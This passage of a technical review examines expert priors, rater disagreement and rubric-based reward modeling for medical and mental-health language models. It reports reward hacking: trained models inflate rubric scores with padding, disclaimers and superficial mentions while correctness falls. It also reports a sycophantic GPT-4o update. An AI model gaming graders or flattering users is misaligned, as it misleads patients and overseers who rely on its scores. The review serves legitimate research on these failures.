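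A better rubric could still isolate the dispute. A clear role statement earns a 4 on the published scale, but the scale doesn't specify whether a referral to a professional counts as one. If the question were "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?", Raters A and C would probably agree almost every time, and would then differ only on whether a reply has to say so.

The psychiatrists also disagreed about predictions. The scale for likelihood of harm uses probabilities, with a 4 meaning a 1–20% chance that the user will act on harmful content, but its ICC was only 0.161. Ratings of likelihood and severity had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists were probably recording one overall impression of risk. Rater C gave high scores on both factors, and the published rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm. If Rater C followed the rubric, this rater considered the replies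 safer than the others did and still found them inadequate, which points to a difference in standards. The paper instead takes the high scores as a sign that Rater C saw more danger.

The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, with one representing each clinical approach. No rater scored the same reply twice, so the study can't distinguish stable convictions from inconsistency. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the raters may have come up with principles to explain choices they made on instinct. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

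### Agreement in two larger comparisons

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians compared pairs of replies to 100 patient questions. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on overall preference. Differences in strictness can't explain these low values, because the clinicians were comparing replies. But κ also falls when one option wins most of the time, and the clinicians usually preferred the same model. Excluding ties, a clinician agreed with the majority of the other five on 80.0% of safety judgments and 65.5% of overall preferences.

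HealthBench, a test of medical AI that grades replies against physicians' criteria, offers much more data. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Unlike Rater C, few were consistently strict or lenient, and the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in judgments. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder could reflect clinical philosophies that matter only in some cases, or inconsistency within individual physicians, which can't be measured here because no physician judged the same case twice.

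Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but on only 13.4% of those in which the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but developers can easily supply it. Before concluding that two physicians hold different standards, they should add the missing facts, such as the patient's age or access to care, and ask again.

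### What averaging hides

If Rater A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On the published scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still too directive, an opinion neither psychiatrist gave. The average also makes this reply look the same as one that everybody rated 3.

Pooling comparisons has a similar effect. Suppose half the experts favor replies with an AI notice by a score difference of 2, and the other half favor replies without one by the same amount. Each group chooses the reply it favors 88% of the time, but the combined data show an even split. The reward model learns a difference of zero, as it would if none of the experts cared about the notice.

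More sophisticated label-cleaning methods can also erase a minority standard. *REALM* (2026) treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, and learns how reliable each annotator is. This is sensible for careless annotators, but a psychiatrist who consistently applied an unusual standard would look like someone who often guesses. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a fourth physician decided whether a reply met a criterion when two reviewers disagreed. Adjudication suits criteria with a factual answer, but on a question of standards the fourth physician's decision is only one more opinion.

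### Keeping the positions apart

One alternative is a mixture that keeps a separate score for each expert position. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, so that every label records it. But developers shouldn't combine standards in the same way as forecasts. In a linear pool, Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the expert who best predicts the raters' choices. Developers want this for forecasts, but a standard would gain weight only because more raters share it. Developers should therefore set the weights for standards deliberately, and might vary them by setting. A crisis line could rely mainly on experts whose approach suits people in crisis, whereas developers of a general-purpose assistant don't know who the next user will be.

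A less demanding option is to preserve the amount of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each reply a variance as well as an average score, and trains on the share of annotators who chose each reply rather than on the majority verdict. The method also needs quality labels for individual replies, because comparisons alone can't determine both numbers: doubling every score difference and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A high variance could then trigger a more cautious reply or a human review, which is how Jafari and colleagues would use expert disagreement.

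Developers can also train a separate reward model for each objective and choose openly how much weight each one gets. Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had recently experienced a mental health disorder, and 62.7% rated empathy as the most important of five qualities. Safety was not among the five, but the researchers added it as a requirement of clinical practice. GPT-5 played patients based on the survey answers, supplied the preference data, and judged the results. A model trained for empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A model trained with equal weights on the two objectives won 77.6% and 62.6%. Developers can see that equal weighting lowered the empathy win rate by 16 points and raised the safety win rate by about 15, and can debate whether that tradeoff is acceptable.

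However, giving a quality a weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of it. When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained a model on five qualities plus safety, it won 52.3% of its safety comparisons, against 46.8% for the untrained model, and its advantage in direct comparisons was not statistically significant. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in empathy can outweigh a loss of safety, so safety is not the hard constraint they call it. A true constraint would reject any reply below a safety threshold before comparing its other qualities.

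Another option is to record what kind of agreement the experts reached. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, classify each statement using both the experts' ratings and their reasons:

| Type of consensus | What the experts did | How developers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agreed, for shared reasons | A prior with substantial weight |
| Operational | 67–74% agreed, and the rest had minor reservations | A prior with little weight |
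| Conditional | Ratings varied, but the reasons named the conditions that mattered | Separate priors for each condition |
| Divergent | Neither the ratings nor the reasons could be reconciled | No shared prior, and an explicit decision |

The last column extends their scheme to reward models. They tested the scheme on advice about endurance and strength training, with six senior experts per panel, and relied on one facilitator to interpret the reasons. The conditional category could be especially useful in mental health. All three psychiatrists said the right reply depends on facts about the user that a rater can't see, so some of their apparent conflicts may come from imagining different users.

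### The case for a prior that resists data

Experts who agree with one another may still disagree with the users or annotators who provide preference data, though they don't always. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) surveyed general users and therapists, and participants rated language models' answers above those of licensed therapists on every dimension. When experts and later raters do conflict, developers have to decide how far the later data should override the expert prior.

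The main argument for making expert priors resistant to later ratings is that raters share biases, which more data doesn't remove. Raters reward length, polish and agreement, and they judge a reply before its consequences appear. As Rater A pointed out, telling someone that they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behavior in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began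 to withdraw the update three days later and described the release as "the wrong call". The expert testers were designers of model behavior, not clinicians, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, but their unease was a better guide to the model's problems than the trial users' approval.

A prior's structure can also limit the effect of raters' biases. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from many hidden factors. The model estimates how strongly a reply shows each factor, multiplies this by the factor's weight, which is the same for all replies, and adds up the results. Priors on the strengths and weights keep them non-negative and push most of them close to zero. This limits the model to a few factors, which is meant to exclude superficial cues.

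Duan and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the worse reply was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.123 for theirs, although neither model had been given any indication that length was a problem. On a standard test of reward models, theirs did as well with 1,000 training examples as the ordinary one did with 20,000. The benefits for language models trained on its scores were less consistent. Across eight tests, one model's average rose from 67.5 to 75.0, with most of the gain coming from two tests, while another's rose only from 62.1 to 62.3. These averages come from the individual test results, and the summary figures in the paper show larger gains.

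This prior, which no expert supplied, assumes only that few factors matter and that none of them can lower a score. It includes no assumption about length. The length result counts as an improvement because the test's designers had made the longer replies worse. If users had good reasons to want more detail, the same reduction could be a loss.

An ordinary prior of fixed weight offers only temporary protection, because enough comparisons will always outweigh it. For lasting resistance, the model must allow for the possibility that all the raters are wrong in the same direction. Suppose the share of users who choose a reply differs from the share who would be better off with it by an unknown bias with standard deviation s. If one comparison has variance σ², then n comparisons measure the second share with a variance of σ²/n + s². They count for

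σ² / (σ²/n + s²)

unbiased comparisons, which can never exceed σ²/s². When users are about evenly split, σ² is 0.25. With s at 10 percentage points, the limit is 25. An expert prior with a weight of 25 would then keep at least half the influence even after a million comparisons.

The same limit would also preserve the experts' mistakes. The preference data can't show whether s was a good choice, because raters' choices reveal only the sum of the benefit and the bias. A large bias therefore looks the same as an expert's mistake.

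### The case for letting the data win

Users know things about their own needs that experts can't observe. A patient knows whether the recommended drug is affordable, whether anyone can drive to the clinic, and whether the last three doctors gave the same advice. Rater C made a similar point in arguing that AI notices matter because nobody rating a reply knows how isolated the user is or what help they can reach. But the raters' ignorance is also a reason to give the user's own choice more weight. Jafari and colleagues add that strict boundaries may drive away people who depend on easily available support, and that replies that cut a supportive conversation short may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care.

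Another objection is that experts may not share a single view for the prior to protect. If the prior resisted data, hiring Rater A instead of Rater C would have given very different results, and user data could never have corrected for that choice. Experts' forecasts also deserve less protection than their confidence suggests, because their 90% intervals often miss the true value.

Preference data may not accurately record what people want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people answer without having an opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever they notice. When raters disagree with experts, developers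 therefore shouldn't assume that the disagreement reflects a need the experts missed.

### Finding out who is wrong

Other kinds of evidence can settle the conflict, but more comparisons of the same kind can't. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer when asked later, in a different order or with different wording. Developers should run these checks on experts as well as users. Consistent raters may still disagree, though, because one may interpret "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

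The other tests in the table change one thing at a time or look beyond the rating itself.

| Test | Evidence against the raters | Evidence against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same comparisons | Users reverse their choices | Experts reverse theirs |
| Pad a reply without adding information | Users start to prefer it | Users don't, so they probably wanted the content of longer replies |
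| Reveal a missing fact | Users switch when they learn that a dose was wrong | Physicians switch when they learn that the patient can't afford the drug |
| Assign replies at random and follow up | Users do worse with the reply they tend to prefer | Users do at least as well with it, contrary to the experts' forecast |

Following up with users gives the strongest evidence because it measures what experts and later raters were both trying to predict, but it is slow and needs many users. If 10% of people who receive one reply seek care, compared with 12% of those who receive the other, developers would need about 3,800 users per reply for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suicide is far too rare for a test of this size to detect a difference, so developers would have to measure substitutes such as calls to a crisis line.

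If users and experts still disagree when they have the same facts and accept the same forecasts, their dispute is about standards. Developers then have to choose whose standard to apply. They also have to disclose which experts' perspectives shaped the system, as Jafari and colleagues recommend.

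## What expert features and rubrics leave out

An omission is harder to correct than a wrong number because disagreement between experts alerts developers to a disputed rating, but nothing alerts them to a consideration that no expert mentioned. Even the badly wrong Beta(80, 20) prior took only 300 comparisons to reverse. If the experts had ruled out the truth altogether, or left out a feature on which it depends, each new comparison would have made the reward model more confident in a wrong answer.

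### Possibilities that start at zero

Bayes' rule can never raise a prior probability of zero, so the probability that an excluded possibility should have received goes to the nearest allowed alternative. Suppose physicians are certain that most users prefer the detailed answer. The developers encode this as a prior on the share of users who prefer it, spread evenly from 50% to 100% with nothing below 50%. If the true share is 40% and the sample matches it, then after 1,000 comparisons the posterior puts 95% probability on a share between 50% and 50.7%. After 10,000, the upper limit is 50.07%. More data makes the range much narrower, but the estimate stays ten points too high.

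Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove more generally that as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever possibilities within the prior are closest to the true distribution of the data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also underlies Cooke's calibration score. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that there can be several closest points, and that the posterior then need not settle. For example, if a prior allows only shares of 30% and 70% when users are in fact evenly split, both values fit equally badly. After 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would favor one of them by at least a million to one about 60% of the time, and further data would sometimes shift the odds to favor the other value.

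A gap in the prior is easy to close once somebody notices it. If the physicians had left just 1% of their probability for shares below 50%, about 140 comparisons would have made that range the more probable one. But they couldn't do the same for a feature missing from the model, because nobody had thought of it.

### The best wrong answer

Suppose the true quality of a medical answer is the sum of its completeness and its correctness, each measured in standard deviations, and the reward model sees only completeness. In the developers' data, the two have a correlation of 0.5, because careful writers tend to be both thorough and accurate. If the developers fit a straight line to ratings of quality, the weight on completeness converges to

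1 + 0.5 = 1.5

The true weight on completeness is 1, but the estimate is 1.5 because it includes credit for correctness, which rises by half a unit on average when completeness rises by one. With 100 rated answers, the 95% range for the weight runs from 1.33 to 1.67, and with 10,000 it runs from 1.48 to 1.52, so more data make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1. A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons would treat the missing feature partly as noise in the raters' choices, and its estimate would converge to about 1.2.

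Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. If both qualities follow bell curves, the model's scores correlate at 0.87 with true quality, and the model picks the better answer in 83% of new pairs from the same source. No model that leaves out correctness can predict quality in those data better than one with a weight of 1.5.

Problems start when a system is trained against the reward model. Suppose the system can gain one unit of completeness by giving up two units of correctness, for instance by adding details it has to guess. Each such exchange raises the reward by 1.5 but lowers true quality by 1. The 0.5 correlation held for earlier answers, but it no longer holds for the answers this training produces.

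In the new answers, each extra unit of completeness comes with two fewer units of correctness. If the developers then refit the weight on these answers, they get 1 − 2 = −1, and the reward model starts to penalize completeness. Each weight is the best fit to its own data, but neither is the true weight. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the theory of learners whose wrong model affects the data they learn from.

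The experts could also have listed correctness and guessed that its weight was probably zero. That guess would have been badly wrong, but ratings would have corrected it. Leaving the feature out is the same as being certain that its weight is zero.

Robotics researchers have studied the problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot to make it keep farther away from her, but the robot's set of possible objectives doesn't include her distance. A standard learner attributes the push to one of the features it does have, and changes its objective in a way she didn't intend. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help because, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains, such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct, not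 whether any of them is. In both papers, the robot instead estimates how well its hypotheses can explain a person's input, and learns less from input that none of them explains. This reduced unintended learning in a user study, but it can't identify the missing feature.

Developers can also be wrong about which options a person had. If physicians write example answers in a form that accepts only 500 characters, a reward model trained without accounting for the limit may learn to score detailed answers lower. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies these errors and finds that their effects differ, and that some neither help nor hurt on average. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem because developers know which two answers the rater saw.

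*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm an omission can do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force tradeoffs among them all. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and improve its score. In one example, a recommendation system optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can go to an extreme without lowering overall utility.

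Medical answers fit this model only loosely, because correctness and completeness don't compete for a fixed resource and an answer can't be worse than entirely false. But readers have limited attention, and every added claim is another chance to be wrong.

### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric makes the list of features explicit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubric scores as a generalization of training on problems with checkable answers, where a single criterion, a match with the correct answer, carries all the weight. For open-ended questions, each prompt gets its own list, and a grader, usually a language model, marks every criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then calculate

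reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

ignoring the signs of the weights. The reward lies between 0 and 1. A rubric for the patient with chest pain might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains when to call an ambulance | +10 |
| Lists at least three possible causes | +6 |
| Describes the tests a doctor may order | +3 |
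| Recommends a follow-up visit | +3 |
| Recommends a prescription drug | −3 |

An answer that only explains when to call an ambulance scores (10 + 3)/25 = 0.52. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but does everything else right scores (6 + 3 + 3 + 3)/25 = 0.60, so three lesser criteria together outweigh the most important one. An answer that satisfies every criterion scores 1.00 even if it contains an invented survival statistic, because no criterion covers invented facts.

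*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes such lists in Bayesian terms. General principles act as a prior over possible criteria, and the rubric for a particular prompt is usually a point estimate, a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what the score should measure, then corresponds to overfitting that guess. A criterion that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, like correctness in the linear example.

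In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on how far omissions can mislead each training step. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The error in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the system, is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the system. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit in proportion to its weight, but developers can't calculate the limit because they don't know which criteria are missing.

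### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate two causes of reward hacking: graders that give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, and rubrics that leave out things that matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

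But a strong grader did not make the answers better overall. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges who never saw the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

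The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a specific fact, a disclaimer or formatting, and 8.6% to criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those without understanding the case.

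Language models wrote these training rubrics, which come from a public collection called RubricHub, so human experts weren't directly responsible for the gap. But the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench lean the same way, with 76.1% of the weight rewarding presence and 22.5% rewarding absence. The conflict was milder when Mahmoud and colleagues tested the trained model on HealthBench questions. Its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that didn't end in a tie. However, the model hadn't trained on the physicians' rubrics, so this comparison can't show what training on them would do.

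Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about presence criteria correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once. The 78.4% figure also depends partly on how heavily the judges' instructions penalize errors and padding. The prompt for judging without a rubric told judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one trained model beat the untrained model 20.7% of the time under this prompt and 88.6% under a different one. The growth in incorrect claims is firmer evidence of harm, because Mahmoud and colleagues counted claims separately.

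*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a clinical study from September, tested the same concern with clinician-written criteria that were not used in training. After the small model Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its rubric coverage, the weighted share of detailed HealthBench criteria that its answers met, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness, the score on the clinicians' held-out criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness dropped by 20 points within the first 50 of 300 steps. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. Another language model graded the answers, but it scored both measures, so a generally harsh or lenient grader can't explain why one rose and the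 other fell.

The study also showed that developers can detect the incentive before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so the difference between an answer with the key advice and one without it was barely detectable.

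Results varied by field in similar experiments, with appropriateness falling by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rising by 16 in writing. All the models in these comparisons were also far smaller than the leading ones, which may have enough medical knowledge to add detail with fewer errors.

### Omissions and the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to combining criteria with a weighted sum. A correct triage decision can then earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. In one version, they grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and a model meets two of them only 20% of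 the time each, independently. Meeting the third would always earn a third of the group's weight under a sum, but an average of only 4% under the all-or-nothing rule, so easy criteria lose most of their value when met alone.

This change raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. Cutting answer length by 42% had almost no effect (27.1), so length alone did not cause the loss.

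These results show that summing the criteria matters, but they leave most of the loss unexplained. With a single overall score, the model no longer earns separate credit for easy criteria, yet appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model. Omissions probably explain part of that gap, because no criterion discouraged the model from burying its decision under extra material, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. Training the model to imitate complete example answers from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, possibly because whole answers also convey qualities that no criterion names, such as putting the urgent advice first.

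The paper's own method, ProRubric, combines all-or-nothing groups with failure clauses. A failure clause cancels a group's credit if the answer does something specified, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else it contains. The grouping only makes it harder for an answer to make up for missing one existing criterion by meeting another, while the failure clauses add content the rubric was missing. ProRubric scored 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference that could be due to chance given the variation between runs.

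### Repairs that add missing content

Developers can try to write down what a bad answer does. In a qualitative comparison, *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that without criteria designed to prevent reward hacking, the trained model tended to produce stray artifacts and overlong answers that misled the grader. With them, its answers were more coherent and relevant. Ryu and colleagues measured the effect of a similar change by adding two general criteria to every medical rubric, one requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The criteria raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 3.1% to 4.3%, and from 7.1% to 18.5% on HealthBench.

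One likely reason for the weak effect is that each of these criteria is scored only once for the whole answer. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, so failing one usually lowers the score only slightly. Once an error has caused an answer to fail a criterion, further errors under that criterion don't lower the score.

Rubrics may work better when they specify what a good answer should include than when they penalize a mistake. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repairs a rubric after it has ranked a worse clinical answer above a better one. A language model proposes new criteria, and the method keeps a criterion only if it scores the better answer higher. The instructions tell the model to prefer positive criteria, such as a specific threshold that the better answer gave, because a negative criterion "can only forbid one phrasing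 of the evasion". A model penalized for saying "it depends on your situation" can still be vague in other words, but to meet a criterion that requires the temperature at which a feverish baby needs a doctor, it has to state one.

Rezaei and colleagues look for missing criteria throughout training. For each prompt, their method compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from a reference model. Another language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates before the next update. Starting from rubrics written by people, the method improved results by up to 8% compared with leaving those rubrics unchanged. In tests by Ryu and colleagues that started from RubricHub's machine-generated rubrics, it raised the win rate over the untrained model from 3.1% to 10.6%. The method can only find differences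 between the answers it compares, and it instructs the language model not to add criteria from its own knowledge, so it won't add a drug's price to the rubric if neither answer mentions it.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for omissions before training begins. A language model writes bad answers that satisfy every item in the rubric, and a repair step revises the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. In the simplest example, a rubric checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia still gets full marks. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. They also gave the best results in 13 of 15 training settings. The search can find defects that no ordinary answer has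 exposed yet. But in the main experiments the same language model wrote the bad answers and did the judging, repairing and reviewing, so the rubrics would probably still omit any consideration that model misses.

### Repairs that slow exploitation

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one general criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns credit only some of the time. During training, a stronger grader scored the models on questions from other sources. Peak scores on the medical test were about the same, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it for the largest model. Later in training, dropping half the criteria kept the average score higher than training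 without dropout did, by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with it. The model still trains on the same rubric when averaged over many steps, so dropout can't add a criterion the rubric lacks. The results come from one run per condition.

Changing the weights has the same limitation, because a missing criterion has no weight to increase. Ryu and colleagues gave more weight to criteria about absence, which raised the win rate on RubricHub's medical questions from 3.1% to 8.5% but lowered it on HealthBench from 7.1% to 6.3%. *Rubric Dropout* tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most. The method ended at 27.0%, below the unrepaired rubric's 28.2%. The extra weight may have gone to criteria that the model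 was learning to exploit.

Graders can also give credit for content that an answer lacks, and clearer wording in the rubric helps with this. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. Two grader models still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. A vague criterion makes this more likely. If a rubric asks whether an answer "considers the patient's location", a grader may accept a remark that guidelines vary by region, though the answer should have asked where the patient lives. MetaRubric rewrites such criteria during training and gives credit only for content that is present and supported. It improved accuracy on a biomedical question test by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed grader. But its revisions are designed to preserve the original requirements, so they can't add one that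 the experts forgot.

### Measuring precision as well as coverage

A standard rubric reward resembles recall in search, the share of wanted items that a search finds. It has no counterpart to precision, the share of found items that are wanted. Ryu and colleagues add one in a method called FORK, which splits an answer into sentences and measures precision as the share that are both factually correct and necessary. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either is low. An answer with 90% coverage and 10% precision gets 0.18, whereas a simple average would give it 0.50. Each additional error lowers the reward, which isn't true when a single criterion covers the whole answer.

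The table compares repairs that Ryu and colleagues tested on the same base model. Before training, the model's rubric coverage was 22.6% and its answers averaged 2,432 characters.

| Reward used in training | Win rate over untrained model, RubricHub medical | Win rate, HealthBench | Rubric coverage, RubricHub medical | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
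| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 18.5% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Criteria added during training | 10.6% | 22.1% | 38.7% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 65.4% | 71.6% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| Precision and coverage (FORK) | 68.0% | 74.1% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

The overall-preference reward comes from a grader that compares each new answer with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. Training on this reward achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK but less than half the gain in coverage. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) also combined rubric rewards with overall preferences, and in its experiments on chat, science and medicine, its method outperformed training on either one alone and simpler ways of adding them together. An overall judgment can reflect a quality that nobody wrote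 down, if the judge notices it.

The win rates in the table probably make FORK and the overall-preference reward look better than they are, because they come from the judging prompt that penalizes errors and padding, which both rewards target directly. Still, the large gap between these two rewards and the rest suggests that correctness and brevity were among the main things the rubrics left out.

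FORK could make other omissions worse, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to satisfy a criterion in the rubric. If the physicians left out affordability, a sentence mentioning a cheaper drug that works equally well would not affect the standard reward. FORK would count that sentence as unnecessary and lower the score, so training would tend to remove advice that the patient needed. Developers who add a precision reward should therefore look for missing positive criteria first, for example by asking patients and physicians which sentences marked as unnecessary they would keep.

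## How a prior shapes the preference data collected after it

When developers collect preference data in rounds, the prior affects which comparisons each round contains. It shapes the reward model's scores, training against those scores shapes what the system writes, and raters compare only what the system writes. If experts condemn a type of answer, training may remove it from the system's output, and then raters can't disagree with the experts by preferring it. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they assume that relevant comparisons keep arriving, whatever the prior.

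Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe this loop. In each round, the current system writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. The developers then update the reward model, and after it the system. The ideal updated system gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability before reward training) × e^(r/β)

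where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training holds the system to its starting point. Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. With β at 0.02, a score lower by 0.2 divides an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same difference means only that raters prefer the other answer 55% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but a mild preference in the prior can still make an answer very rare.

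### A style that nobody tries

Suppose a medical assistant can reply in two styles. Style A answers at once, and the developers know from long use that it satisfies 50% of users. Style B first asks about the patient's situation. Physicians expect users to find this annoying, and state a Beta(2, 18) prior for the share it will satisfy, which has a mean of 10% and a weight of 20 comparisons. In fact, style B would satisfy 70%.

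If 40 users saw style B and 28 of them were satisfied, the estimate for B would rise to 30/60, equal to the estimate for style A. But a greedy learner always picks the option with the highest current estimate, so it picks A, at 50%, over B, at 10%. More data on A doesn't change the estimate for B, so the learner picks A forever and satisfies 20 fewer users in every 100 than it could. Bad luck can have the same effect without an expert prior. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of a greedy learner that tries two options once each. If the better option happens to fail and the worse one succeeds, the learner never tries the better one again.

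Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, leaves room for doubt. In each round, the learner draws one plausible value for each option from its posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore picks each option with the probability that the option is best, given the prior and the data so far. Style A's value is always 50%, so the learner tries style B only when it draws a value above 50%. Under Beta(2, 18), the chance of this equals the chance of getting at most one head in 19 tosses of a fair coin:

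(1 + 19) / 2^19 = 20 / 524,288

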